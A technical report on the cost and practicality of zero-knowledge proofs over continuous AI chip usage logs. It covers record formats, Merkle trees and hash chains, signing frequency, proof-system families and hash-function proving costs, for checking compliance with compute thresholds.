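# The cost and readiness of zero-knowledge proofs over continuous AI compute logs

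## Usage logs, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff laid the groundwork in the 1980s, and engineers now use such proofs mainly in blockchains. The operator of an AI data center could use them to prove statements about its chips' usage logs, such as that total use stayed below a legal limit, to a regulator, auditor or treaty partner without showing them the logs. Whether this is practical for a continuous log that gains millions of records a day depends on engineering and cost.

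### What a usage record holds

The logs consist of readings that operators already collect from their AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to catch faults and manage power. NVIDIA, which makes many of these chips, offers a service called Fleet Intelligence that streams the readings from a whole fleet to one dashboard.

A usage record is one entry in such a log, and it needs an identifier for the chip, a time, and a measure of the work the chip has done since its last entry. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists the readings that the company's monitoring software can return, including some suitable for these records. Field 54 is a unique identifier for the chip. Field 1086 is a running count of the clock cycles in which the chip's tensor circuits, the parts that multiply matrices, were active. Field 156 is the energy the chip has used, in millijoules, since its driver software last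 loaded. Subtracting the previous reading of either counter from the current one gives a measure of the work done in between, as long as the counter wasn't reset. None of these fields counts arithmetic operations. The number of operations in a tensor cycle depends on the chip and the number format, so applying a rule written in operations requires converting the logged readings.

With one 128-byte record per chip per minute, 100,000 chips produce 144 million records a day, or about 18 gigabytes.

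An operator might have to prove facts about its usage logs because several rules depend on the amount of computing used. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

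Operators could simply hand over their logs, but they have good reasons to refuse. Network operators face the same problem with traffic logs, which An, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* as full of internal policies and patterns of user activity. Chip logs also reveal a lot, even though they contain no prompts, data or model weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using only nine standard counters read once a second on nine GPU models. Records taken once a minute carry less signal, but a year of them would probably still show a competitor when a company started a large training run and how many chips it used. The stakes are higher between states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues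 (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the transparency that verification now requires could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology to rivals.

Petrie and colleagues also describe an exchange that both sides would prefer, in which chips A, B and C issue receipts for X, Y and Z FLOP and the verifier learns only that the sum is less than L. In their design, a tamper-proof processor beside each chip adds the amounts. A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator add them on its own untrusted computers, because the verifier could check the proof instead of trusting the processor for that step.

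### Fixing a log without showing it

Take a log of three records and a limit of 100 units of work.

| Record | Chip | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 09:00 | 40 |
| 2 | B | 09:00 | 25 |
| 3 | A | 09:01 | 30 |

The total is 95, so the operator complies. Before proving this, the operator must commit to the log's contents, because otherwise it could invent a compliant log whenever someone asked.

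The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards agency NIST, defines a common one, SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes. NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the data, or find two different inputs with the same hash. Changing the 40 in record 1 to 39 gives an entirely different hash. Usage records are easy to guess, though, so a verifier who knows the chip and the minute could hash every plausible work value until one matched. The operator therefore adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

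A hash chain links the records in order. Writing H for the hash function, the operator computes c1 = H(record 1), then c2 = H(c1, record 2), then c3 = H(c2, record 3). The last value depends on every record and on their order, so if the operator alters, drops or swaps a record after publishing c3, the chain will no longer end at the published value. Adding a record takes one more step however long the log is, which suits a chip that keeps its own log. Lookups are less efficient, because the operator must supply every later record to show that record 1 belongs to the chain.

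A Merkle tree solves that by hashing in pairs. The IETF, the body that sets internet standards, specifies a version that works for any number of records, which it uses for public logs of website certificates. For the toy log the steps are:

- Hash each record with a 0 in front: a = H(0, record 1), b = H(0, record 2), c = H(0, record 3).
- Join the first two with a 1 in front: g = H(1, a, b).
- Join the result with the leftover: root = H(1, g, c).

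The 0s and 1s prevent anyone from passing off an inner value such as g as a record. The root is a commitment, a short value that fixes the whole dataset without revealing it. To show that record 1 is in the log, the operator hands over the record and the hashes b and c, and the verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches the commitment. For a log of 144 million records, the operator hands over at most 28 hashes with the record, which take up less than a kilobyte.

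Merkle trees also suit logs that grow. Suppose a fourth record arrives, with hash d. A verifier can use c, d and g to rebuild both the old root, H(1, g, c), and the new one, H(1, g, H(1, c, d)), and so confirm that the operator only added to the log. But a dishonest operator can still show different versions of the log to different people, as the IETF points out for its own logs. A regulator and a treaty partner would have to compare the roots they receive to detect this.

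Hashes fix the content of a log but don't show who wrote it, so the chip also needs a digital signature. Chip A holds a private key, and everyone else knows the matching public key. The chip uses its private key and the hash of record 1 to compute a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If the operator later edits the record, the check fails. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips already sign evidence with certificates on the device, and Fleet Intelligence collects this evidence. NVIDIA uses it to confirm that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but the check doesn't cover how much work the chip did.

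### Proving the total

Once the root is published, the simplest check is for the operator to give the verifier all three records. The verifier hashes them, compares the resulting root with the published one, and adds 40, 25 and 30, but this means seeing the whole log.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator keep its records private. The operator proves the statement "I know three records that hash to this root, and their work values add up to less than 100." The root and the limit are public, and the records are what cryptographers call the witness. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the properties that such a proof must have. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true statement, for example when the total is 95, if both sides follow the rules. Soundness means that no prover with feasible computing power can get a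 false statement accepted, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. More precisely, the verifier could have produced everything it saw by itself, without the records.

Proofs about logs need a stronger form of soundness, which Lavin and colleagues call knowledge soundness. It means that a prover who convinces the verifier must actually have a valid witness, which here is a set of records that matches the root and has a total below 100. Proving only that such records exist would be worthless. A 32-byte root is tiny compared with the number of possible logs, so some other set of records with the same root and a total below 100 almost certainly exists, and an operator with a real total of 130 could truthfully say so. With knowledge soundness, the operator must have the records, and since nobody can feasibly find a second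 set with the same root, they must be the log the operator committed to.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the records beyond the statement being proved, but that statement can itself disclose sensitive information. Proving that a total is less than 100 reveals less than proving that it is exactly 95. A verifier who receives a proven total for every chip in every minute has the log, even though the proofs reveal nothing more.

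A proof could satisfy all these definitions and still be long, taking as much time to check as the log takes to read. A succinct proof is small, and checking it is much faster than redoing the computation. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is succinct and also non-interactive, meaning that the prover sends one message that any number of verifiers can check later. A SNARK hides its inputs only if its designers add zero knowledge. STARKs are proofs of the same kind built from hash functions.

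### Four costs

Four quantities determine whether such a proof is practical. Prover time is the computing needed to make the proof. Prover memory is the most data the prover must hold at once while making it. Proof size is the amount of data the operator must send and the verifier must store. Verifier time is how long the check takes.

The system of An and colleagues shows how unequal they can be, and it is a close relative of a chip-log prover. Four simulated routers wrote traffic records and published a hash of their logs every five seconds. The network operator then merged the records into a Merkle tree and proved that it had merged them correctly. For 3,000 records, a 16-core workstation needed about 87 minutes to make that proof. A query over the merged log, such as a filtered sum, took another 16 minutes or so. The proof came to 256 bytes, and checking it took 3 milliseconds. (The public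 output that went with it was larger and grew with the log, to about 177 kilobytes.)

At 1.74 seconds a record, a single workstation would need almost eight years to prove one day's log from 100,000 chips. This is a poor forecast because An and colleagues ran the job as an ordinary program on a general-purpose proving system, where updating the Merkle tree took most of the time. They estimate that the work requires roughly 35,000 hashes, and they cite a specialized prover that handles 600,000 hashes a second on a laptop. Prover time can therefore vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the method. Verification takes only a few milliseconds, which hardly matters in either case.

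The imbalance between proving and verifying appears across the field. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), who reviewed and measured proofs of AI training and inference in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, write that "verification is cheap; proving is the bottleneck." One cause is that proofs work with numbers in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime. In some systems these numbers are about 256 bits wide, so one multiplication takes many of a chip's native steps. The prover must also account for every intermediate value of the computation, most of which a normal program would discard, and then commit to all of that data. For one common type of commitment, Xia and colleagues cite 463 seconds on a high-end server processor for about 1.1 gigabytes. Data that does not fit in memory also has to be moved in and out, which takes more time.

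Adding up a log is much simpler than running a neural network, and the sums add almost no work for the prover. The hashes are harder because SHA-256 operates on individual bits, which is fast on a processor but awkward to express as equations over a finite field. The prover also has to prove at least one hash per record.

Too little memory can stop a proof altogether. Xia and colleagues found that a proof of one fine-tuning setup for a 13-billion-parameter model would not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. An operator can usually get around this limit by splitting the log into pieces, but splitting doesn't solve the problem of slow proving when the log never ends. More machines can share the work, but together they have to prove a day's records in a day or less, on average, or the backlog will keep growing.

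### What a proof over a log cannot show

Suppose chip A did 400 units of work at 09:00 but its record gives 40, and a chip C in the building never wrote a record at all. The operator can still produce a valid proof that the total is below 100, because the proof establishes only that the answer follows from the committed records. It doesn't establish that the readings were accurate or that every chip kept a log.

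An and colleagues openly assume that routers record traffic faithfully. That assumption is hard to defend for AI chips whose operator has something to hide. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs, including the high-end H100, have no sealed logging, and that whoever controls the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe a replay attack, in which the operator records the readings of a permitted job and plays them back while running a hidden one. A signature does not help if the chip signs whatever number the host's software supplies. Ansari rates on-chip metering that could resist such tampering as still requiring research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years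 to build it and another four years before enough chips have it.

Missing records are a partly separate problem. If each chip signs its own hash chain, a record missing from the middle breaks the chain, and the operator can prove in zero knowledge that no chain has a gap. The operator can also prove that every chip on an agreed list wrote a record every minute, but the list has to come from a source other than the proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that signed certificates of chip activity force full disclosure only if the verifier can separately establish the operator's total computing, for example by knowing how many chips the operator has.

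A total can mislead even when a developer reports it honestly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the case of a developer who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 times as much, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Outside measurements can narrow these gaps but not close them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that a power meter can only show that the amount of hidden computing falls within a range.

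## Counting the records, hashes and signatures to be proved

Proving time depends on which operations the proof covers and how many of each. For a usage log, the operations that matter are hashes and signature checks. An operator can count both before choosing a proof system. The design of the log can change the counts more than a thousandfold.

### The reference workload

In the running example, 100,000 chips each write one 128-byte record a minute, or 1,440 a day. The load is proportional to how often the chips write.

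| One record per chip every | Records a day | Records a second | Data a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 2.4 million | 28 | 0.3 GB |
| minute | 144 million | 1,667 | 18 GB |
| second | 8.64 billion | 100,000 | 1.1 TB |

The readings come from running counters, so one hourly record captures the same total work as sixty records a minute apart. But the hourly record shows less about when the work happened, and a counter reset can erase the count of up to an hour of work instead of a minute. Recording every second would match the sampling rate of Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, but it would multiply the proving load by sixty compared with recording every minute.

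The load is at least predictable, because chips write on a schedule. Even if all 100,000 report at the same moment each minute, the prover has until the next minute to process their records. Load on a blockchain can be much less even. In *Guppy*, Danezis, Maram and colleagues (2026) measured a month of activity on Sui, a blockchain whose state they wanted to keep in a provable Merkle tree. Updates to its objects averaged 336 a second but peaked at a rate equivalent to about 8,700 a second, so a prover sized for the average would have fallen behind.

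A site of 100,000 chips is large but far from the largest. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company documents, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first, with the computing power of 1.475 million NVIDIA H100 chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second, with the equivalent of 1.019 million. These figures measure computing speed, while the number of records depends on the number of chips, because each chip writes one record a minute regardless of its speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, and NVIDIA's newer chips run at about two and a half times that speed.

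Actual chip counts are scarcer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites the owner's stock-market filing, which lists 110,000 GB200 processors, then 110,000 GB300s, then at least 220,000 more GB300s by June 2026, for a total of at least 440,000 chips. Epoch interprets such figures as individual GPUs, although a GB200 module holds two. At the same ratio of chips to computing power, the site would now have about 580,000. For Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives about 50,000 chips in the first of eight buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that the site has had 302,400 of the newer B300 chips since November 1, 2026, which is consistent with a total near 400,000. The reference workload is therefore equivalent to roughly two of Abilene's eight buildings.

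The site with the most computing power doesn't necessarily produce the most records. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, ran nearly 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* equates these to 300,000 H100s. The site has since grown to 818,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips are all still Trainium2s, there are roughly 1.3 million of them, and they would produce 1.9 billion records a day. Colossus 2 has nearly twice the computing power but would produce less than half as many records.

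Epoch AI also tracks the largest computing capacity at a single site, which was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months since. The number of chips has grown more slowly because newer chips are more powerful. Logs grow with the number of chips, so the volume of logs to be proved grows more slowly than computing capacity.

### From records to hashes

Under NIST's standard, SHA-256 first pads every message with a 1 bit, some zeros and the message's length, which adds at least 9 bytes. It then applies a routine called the compression function to each 64-byte block of the padded message. The number of compressions largely determines how much computation it takes to prove a SHA-256 hash.

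For one record in a Merkle tree the sum goes as follows:

- The leaf hash covers a 1-byte tag, the 128-byte record and the padding, 138 bytes in all. That needs three blocks, so three compressions.
- Joining two hashes covers a 1-byte tag, two 32-byte hashes and the padding, 74 bytes in all. That needs two compressions.
- A tree over n records has n − 1 joins, so each record accounts for about one.

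Each record therefore takes five compressions, or 720 million a day for the reference workload. Writing records hourly lowers the daily total to 12 million, and writing them every second raises it to 43 billion. The secret random number that hides each record adds no compressions, because 32 bytes of randomness are enough and the three blocks have 54 bytes free.

Joining the hashes takes little time outside a proof. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, reports a time of 1.36 seconds for computing a root over one million stored leaf hashes. At that rate, all the joins for a day of the reference workload would take a little over three minutes. The count matters only because the operator must also prove each compression.

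Shortening the records is an easy way to reduce the hashing. With a 32-byte secret, a record of up to 86 bytes fits into two blocks instead of three, which cuts the day's total to 576 million compressions. Eighty-six bytes is enough for a chip identifier, a time and half a dozen counters. The only loss is room for extra readings that an auditor might later want.

### A fresh tree for each batch, or one standing tree

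The figure of five compressions assumes that the operator builds a new tree over each batch of records and never updates it. Existing designs for sensor logs work similarly. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits a stream of sensor readings into chunks, builds a Merkle tree over them and stores the root in a trusted place. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026) proposes storing readings in daily files, each with its own Merkle construction. A chip operator could build a tree every minute and chain each day's 1,440 roots together, which would fix their order with negligible extra hashing.

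A standing tree has one leaf per chip, which holds that chip's latest reading or running total, and every new record changes a leaf. For 100,000 chips the tree needs 17 levels, since 2^17 is 131,072. To prove one change, the prover hashes from the old leaf up to the old root, to show that the old value was in the tree. It then replaces the value and hashes up all 17 levels again to get the new root. Danezis and colleagues give the general count as 2·N·d hashes for N updates to a tree of depth d, which here is 34 hashes per record, compared with two for a fresh tree.

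With SHA-256, 34 joins take 68 compressions, and hashing the record adds three more. The reference workload would then need about 10 billion compressions a day, 14 times as many as with fresh trees. An and colleagues faced the same overhead with their router logs. They estimated 35,000 hashes for 3,000 records in a tree of depth 11, which is about 12 hashes a record, or roughly one path from leaf to root for each. A fresh tree over the same records would have needed about 6,000 hashes.

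Standing trees make sense when few leaves change. Sui holds about 2^30 objects, and at most about 10,000 change in a second, so updating the tree takes far less work than rebuilding it. In a chip log, every leaf changes every minute. The updates then share most of the upper levels, so the prover can hash the whole old tree once and the whole new tree once instead of following 100,000 separate paths. That takes about four hashes, or ten compressions, per record. A standing tree therefore needs about twice as much hashing as fresh trees, as long as the operator handles each minute's records together.

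A standing tree probably isn't worth even that. It lets an inspector ask for any chip's current state and check the answer against a single root. But each usage record already carries a running counter, so the tree for the latest minute holds the latest reading of every chip except those that have no record for that minute. The verifier would want to know about those chips in any case.

An operator can also drop the tree over individual records and hash a chip's whole day of 1,440 records as one long message, as Danezis and colleagues suggest for a small, fixed set of values. The message fills 2,880 blocks, plus one or so for the padding and a single secret, so each record takes about two compressions. The operator then needs a tree only to join the 100,000 daily hashes, but can't show an inspector one record without handing over that chip's entire day or making another proof. A hash chain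 on each chip falls between this method and a tree over individual records, at three compressions a record.

| Commitment | Compressions per record | Compressions a day | Needed to show one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long hash per chip per day | 2 | 288 million | the chip's whole day |
| Hash chain per chip | 3 | 432 million | every later record in the chain |
| Fresh tree every minute | 5 | 720 million | 17 hashes |
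| Standing tree, all leaves at once | 10 | 1.4 billion | 17 hashes, latest record only |
| Standing tree, leaf by leaf | 71 | 10.2 billion | 17 hashes, latest record only |

The proof has to fix the number of records as well as the root, whichever tree the operator builds. Some trees handle an odd number of hashes by duplicating the last one, which gives the logs [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] the same root. If a, b and c record 40, 25 and 30 units of work, that root fits totals of both 95 and 125. *NovaFabric* used this rule in its early versions, but later versions use a tree that commits to its size.

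### How often each chip signs

If every chip signs every record, a proof that covers the signatures must include 144 million signature checks a day. Signing once an hour reduces this to 2.4 million, and signing once a day to 100,000, because one signature on the last value of a hash chain, or on the root of a tree, covers every record in that chain or tree. A signature check usually takes far more computation to prove than a hash, so the signing frequency tends to matter more than the shape of the tree.

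How much assurance the verifier loses depends on where the records are kept before they are signed. If they are on the operator's host machine, the operator can rewrite a whole day of records before the chip signs them, so the signature gives the verifier little assurance. If the chip adds each record to its own hash chain as it writes the record, it has to store only 32 bytes, and the operator can't change anything afterwards.

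The operator can still cut the power at 23:59, just before the daily signature, and lose the chain since the last one. The verifier then sees that a day is missing but can't tell what was in it, and can't treat every gap as cheating because chips in large clusters crash too often. Since the signing interval is the longest stretch an operator can erase at once, there is good reason to sign every hour if the prover can handle 24 times as many checks. Signing more often than the chip writes records is pointless, because a chip that writes once a minute has nothing new to sign in between.

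The signatures can be checked outside the proof. Danezis and colleagues faced the same problem with signatures from the computers that run a blockchain. They judged that checking these inside the proof would take too much computation unless the signers switched to a signature scheme designed for it. Their proof instead outputs the last value of a hash chain, and the recipient checks the signature on that value in the ordinary way.

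A chip operator could do the same and send the verifier 100,000 signed chain values a day. At 32 bytes for each value and 64 for a typical signature, that is under 10 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check them all in seconds. The proof then contains only hashes. But the verifier learns which chips signed on which days. If each chain includes a secret, the verifier doesn't learn how much work the chips did, but over a few months it would still see the fleet grow and could tell when the operator replaced hardware. Some operators would object to revealing this, and they would have to pay to prove the 100,000 signature checks instead.

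Using fewer signers would also reduce the number of signatures. Petrie and colleagues mention that one of their tamper-proof processors could manage several AI chips in a shared enclosure. With eight chips to an enclosure, daily signing would take 12,500 signatures instead of 100,000. But anyone who extracted a single key could forge the records of eight chips.

### Every record, or only the first and last readings

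The largest saving in hashes comes from using only the first and last counter readings of the day. A chip's work in each minute is its counter reading at the end of the minute minus the reading at the start, so adding up the minutes leaves the day's last reading minus its first. To prove a daily total for 100,000 chips, the operator needs 200,000 readings instead of 144 million. Hashing these in their own tree takes about a million compressions, 720 times fewer than for all 144 million.

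The cancellation fails if the counter resets. Suppose chip A's counter stands at 1,000 at midnight. The chip does 400 units of work, its driver software reloads, the counter restarts from zero, and the chip does another 1,050 units. The last reading minus the first is 50, but the chip did 1,450 units of work. Minute-by-minute records would show the counter dropping from about 1,400 to nearly zero, so the proof could add up the work on each side of the drop and miss at most a minute of it. A proof that uses only the first and last readings can't detect the drop. Monfared and colleagues found that whoever controls the host machine can reset the counters on current GPUs whenever they want.

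The chip could close this gap by including a tamper-resistant count of resets in every signed record. The proof would have to show that the count was the same at both readings, or use an extra pair of readings for each reset. This takes almost no compute to prove, but it needs hardware that the operator can't manipulate.

At a large site, even a correct total of all operations can't show that every model stayed within the EU AI Act's single-model threshold of 10^25 over a training run of several months. Going by Epoch's figure for the H100, a site with 100,000 of them performs that many eight-bit operations across all its work in 14 hours at peak speed, or in about 35 hours at 40% of peak. The operator would have to break the total down by job.

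Proposals for treaty verification need the same breakdown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did and lets the verifier check it. The data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out a version in which the declared uses must add up to a total that the verifier estimates with sensors such as power meters.

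Running counters can handle this too if the chip takes a reading whenever it starts or finishes a job. Ten jobs per chip per day would produce two million readings, which take about ten million compressions. The labels are the weak point because the operator could call a training run something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running some declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust, or classifying them from high-level measurements of the chips. Classification needs frequent readings, which a proof over endpoints leaves out.

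Each chip can still put all 1,440 records into a daily tree and sign the root, even if the operator proves statements about only the first and last. Opening two records in a tree of that size requires proving at most 22 joins and two leaf hashes, which is about 50 compressions per chip, or roughly five million a day for the whole site. The other records remain fixed under the signed root, so a verifier who becomes suspicious of a particular week can demand a full proof over it later.

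That works only if the operator keeps the records and their secrets. An and colleagues note that network operators often discard raw logs to save space and protect privacy. A chip operator doesn't need to discard logs to save space, since 100,000 chips produce less than seven terabytes a year, but one with something to hide might still rather take the penalty for losing a log than produce the proof. A verifier who expects this has to request proofs over every record as the log grows, which means 720 million compressions a day with a new tree every minute.

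## Purpose-built circuits and database provers

Proving a day's log in the running example requires proving 720 million SHA-256 compressions, or about 8,300 a second. A laptop can now prove them dozens of times faster with a circuit designed for the job. A circuit is a computation written as equations over a finite field, the form a prover works with. An and colleagues avoided writing one by running an ordinary program on a virtual processor, which is easier to program but much slower.

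### From a table to a proof

To prove that the toy log's work values of 40, 25 and 30 total less than 100, the prover first writes the computation as a table of field elements. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024), a system that proves answers to database queries, uses private columns for data and intermediate results, fixed columns for constants, and public columns for anything the verifier may see. Adding up the log needs two private columns.

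| Row | Work | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 65 |
| 3 | 30 | 95 |

From row 2 on, each running total must equal the previous one plus the row's work. The limit needs a different rule, called a range check, because a finite field has no negative numbers and no built-in order. The prover subtracts the total from 99, gets 4, and shows that this result lies between 0 and 255. If the total were 130, the difference would be −31. In the field, this equals p − 31, where p is the large prime that defines the field. The check would fail because p − 31 is far above 255.

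Gu and colleagues do range checks by lookup. They put the numbers 0 to 255 in a fixed column, and the proof shows that a value appears in that column without revealing where. They split a 64-bit number into eight 8-bit pieces and look up each piece in the same column.

Next the prover commits to the table. It treats each column as a polynomial that passes through the column's values. For the work column this is W(x) = 10x² − 45x + 75, which gives 40, 25 and 30 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The running total has its own polynomial, S(x). The prover publishes a short commitment to each polynomial, which fixes the polynomial. The prover can later open the commitment at a single point, which means revealing the polynomial's value there with evidence that the value is right.

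The rule for the running total can now be written with polynomials. Let C(x) = S(x) − S(x − 1) − W(x). If the prover added correctly, C is zero at rows 2 and 3, so (x − 2)(x − 3) divides it exactly. The prover also commits to the quotient Q(x), which is −10 in this example.

The verifier then picks a random point, say 10, and the prover opens the polynomials there, giving W(10) = 625, S(10) = 445 and S(9) = 380, so C(10) = −560. The other side is −10 × 8 × 7 = −560, so the verifier accepts. If the operator had written 85 as the last running total, C would be −10 at row 3 instead of zero, and no polynomial Q would make the two sides equal everywhere.

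One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. For a table of a billion rows and a field with 2^128 elements, a false table would pass with a probability of about 1 in 2^98. A real circuit has many rules, which the verifier checks together. It sends another random number, and the prover multiplies the rules by successive powers of that number and adds the results. If any rule fails, the combination almost certainly fails too.

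The verifier doesn't have to be online for this. Lavin and colleagues describe the standard method, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the prover computes the random numbers by hashing its commitments. The prover can't choose convenient numbers, because changing a commitment changes the numbers. The opened values still depend on the private records, so a zero-knowledge version adds random rows to the columns before committing to them, which makes the opened values look random.

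### Three families of proof systems

Most of the differences between proof systems come from how they commit to the table and how they reduce the rules to one check.

Groth16 and PLONK commit with elliptic curves. The prover multiplies each of a long list of fixed points on a curve by one value from the table, then adds up the results. This step, called multi-scalar multiplication, usually takes most of the proving time. The proofs are tiny, but somebody has to generate the fixed points from a secret number and then destroy that number, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Participants normally do this together in a ceremony that is safe as long as at least one of them is honest. Groth16 needs a new ceremony for every circuit, so a regulator that changed the rule to be proved would have to hold another. PLONK can reuse the same points for any circuit up to a given size. A large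 quantum computer could break both systems. Gu and colleagues use a curve-based commitment that needs no secret, but their proofs grow slowly with the size of the table.

STARKs commit with hashes. The prover evaluates each column's polynomial at extra points to make a list at least twice as long as the column, then puts the list into a Merkle tree. Changing one value in the column changes more than half of the list, so random spot checks can catch it. The FRI protocol shows that the list comes from a polynomial of the right size. It splits the polynomial into its even and odd terms, merges the two halves using a random number, and repeats this until only a constant remains. WHIR, a newer protocol, does the same job with fewer spot checks. Neither requires a secret setup, but the proofs are larger because every spot check comes with a Merkle path. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* compared several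 provers on one desktop computer using 256 spot checks, and its STARK proofs were about 1 to 11 megabytes.

Sum-check provers are especially well suited to proving totals. Padded with a zero, the toy column has the four values 40, 25, 30 and 0. In this example, the prover has committed to the column and claims that its total is 95.

- The prover sends the sums of the two halves, 65 and 30. The verifier checks that they add up to 95 and picks a random number, say 3.
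- Both sides move from the first half toward the second by a factor of 3. The claimed sum becomes 65 + 3 × (30 − 65) = −40. The prover does the same to the column, which shrinks to two values, 10 and −50.
- The prover sends 10 and −50. The verifier checks that they add up to −40, picks 2, and computes 10 + 2 × (−50 − 10) = −110.
- The prover opens the committed column at the point (3, 2), and the verifier checks that the value is −110.

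A prover that claimed 85 would have to send two numbers that add up to 85, such as 65 and 20. The next claim would then be −70 instead of −40, and the error would almost certainly persist until the opening exposed it. Each round halves the column, so a billion values take 30 rounds, and the prover's total work is proportional to the length of the column. To prove that the rows follow the rules, instead of proving a total, the prover shows that the errors in all the rows, each multiplied by a random weight, add up to zero. The commitment can use either elliptic curves or hashes, and this choice determines the setup and much of the proof size.

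| Family | Prover's main work | Trusted setup | Typical proof size | Growth in proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve (Groth16, PLONK) | multiplying curve points | per circuit for Groth16, reusable for PLONK | about 1 to 16 KB | slightly faster than the table |
| Hash-based STARK (FRI, WHIR) | polynomial transforms and hashing | none | tens of KB to several MB | slightly faster than the table |
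| Sum-check (Spartan, Binius) | field additions and multiplications, plus the commitment | depends on the commitment | tens of KB or more | close to proportional |

The sizes for elliptic-curve proofs come from *Benchmarks Report* (2026), an independent comparison of 15 systems on an Apple M1 computer. In that comparison, Groth16 proofs are about a kilobyte, but the prover needs 592 megabytes of setup data to prove a SHA-256 hash.

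An operator that sends a few proofs a day to a regulator can tolerate proofs of several megabytes. Proving time matters far more.

### Why the hash function decides the proving time

The sum takes one short row per record. The proof must also show that the records hash to the published root, and the equations for this fill nearly all of the table.

SHA-256 works on 32-bit words with rotations, XORs, ANDs and additions. Each compression uses 600 additions, counted from NIST's standard. In a circuit over single bits, each addition takes 31 ANDs to compute the carries, so the additions take 18,600 ANDs. The other logic takes another 4,096, for a total of about 22,700. Polyhedra's *New speed record in proving Keccak* likewise identifies integer addition as a large part of SHA-256's overhead.

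An algebraic hash is designed to need few equations. Poseidon2 takes a row of field elements, raises them to a small power, mixes them by addition and multiplication by constants, and repeats. The version that *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* ran on the Plonky3 prover has 16 elements of 31 bits. Eight of its rounds cube all 16 elements and 20 rounds cube only one, which makes 148 cubes and therefore about 148 equations.

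The two functions take in nearly the same amount of data per run, 64 bytes for SHA-256 and 62 for Poseidon2. Poseidon2 would need about six runs to hash one usage record and its secret, and one more to add the result to the Merkle tree. Together, these runs would take roughly 1,000 equations per record, compared with about 113,500 for the five SHA-256 compressions.

The gap is wider still over a prime field, where XOR requires a multiplication because a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab. Each bit also takes up a whole field element of 31 bits or more.

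*Benchmark Hash in SNARK* measured the effect using four threads of an Intel i9-13900K desktop processor. In batches of 65,536, Plonky3 proved 833,000 Poseidon2 hashes a second. It proved only 15,000 a second for BLAKE3 and 1,600 for Keccak, which are standard hashes that operate on bits, like SHA-256. Memory use was 97 megabytes for Poseidon2, 4.5 gigabytes for BLAKE3 and 42 gigabytes for Keccak. These settings provide slightly less than 128 bits of provable security, and reaching 128 bits would make the rates a little lower.

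Using Stwo, a STARK prover from the company StarkWare, the same computer proved up to 455,000 Poseidon2 hashes a second and about 13,000 hashes a second for BLAKE2s, another bit-based hash. StarkWare's laptop figure of 600,000 hashes a second, which An and colleagues cite, is therefore plausible for an algebraic hash such as Poseidon2 but about 45 times too high for a standard one such as BLAKE2s. Their system would reach that rate with a prover of this type only if they also changed the hash function.

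Developers report even higher rates for algebraic hashes. According to DailyCoin's *Polygon (POL) Smashes ZK Proving Record*, Plonky3 proved more than two million Poseidon2 hashes a second on a laptop in October 2024. Polyhedra's *Expander, Still the World’s Fastest ZK Prover* reports that the company's prover proved 2.16 million Poseidon hashes a second on a desktop AMD processor and 16 million on a 256-core server.

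If, however, the chips can hash only with SHA-256, the operator can't simply publish a Poseidon2 root, because the chips' signatures cover SHA-256 hashes. It would have to prove, once for every record, that the data under the Poseidon2 root is what the chips hashed with SHA-256. Later proofs about the same records could then use the Poseidon2 root alone. This saves a lot of time if the regulator asks many questions about each day's log, but almost none if it asks only one.

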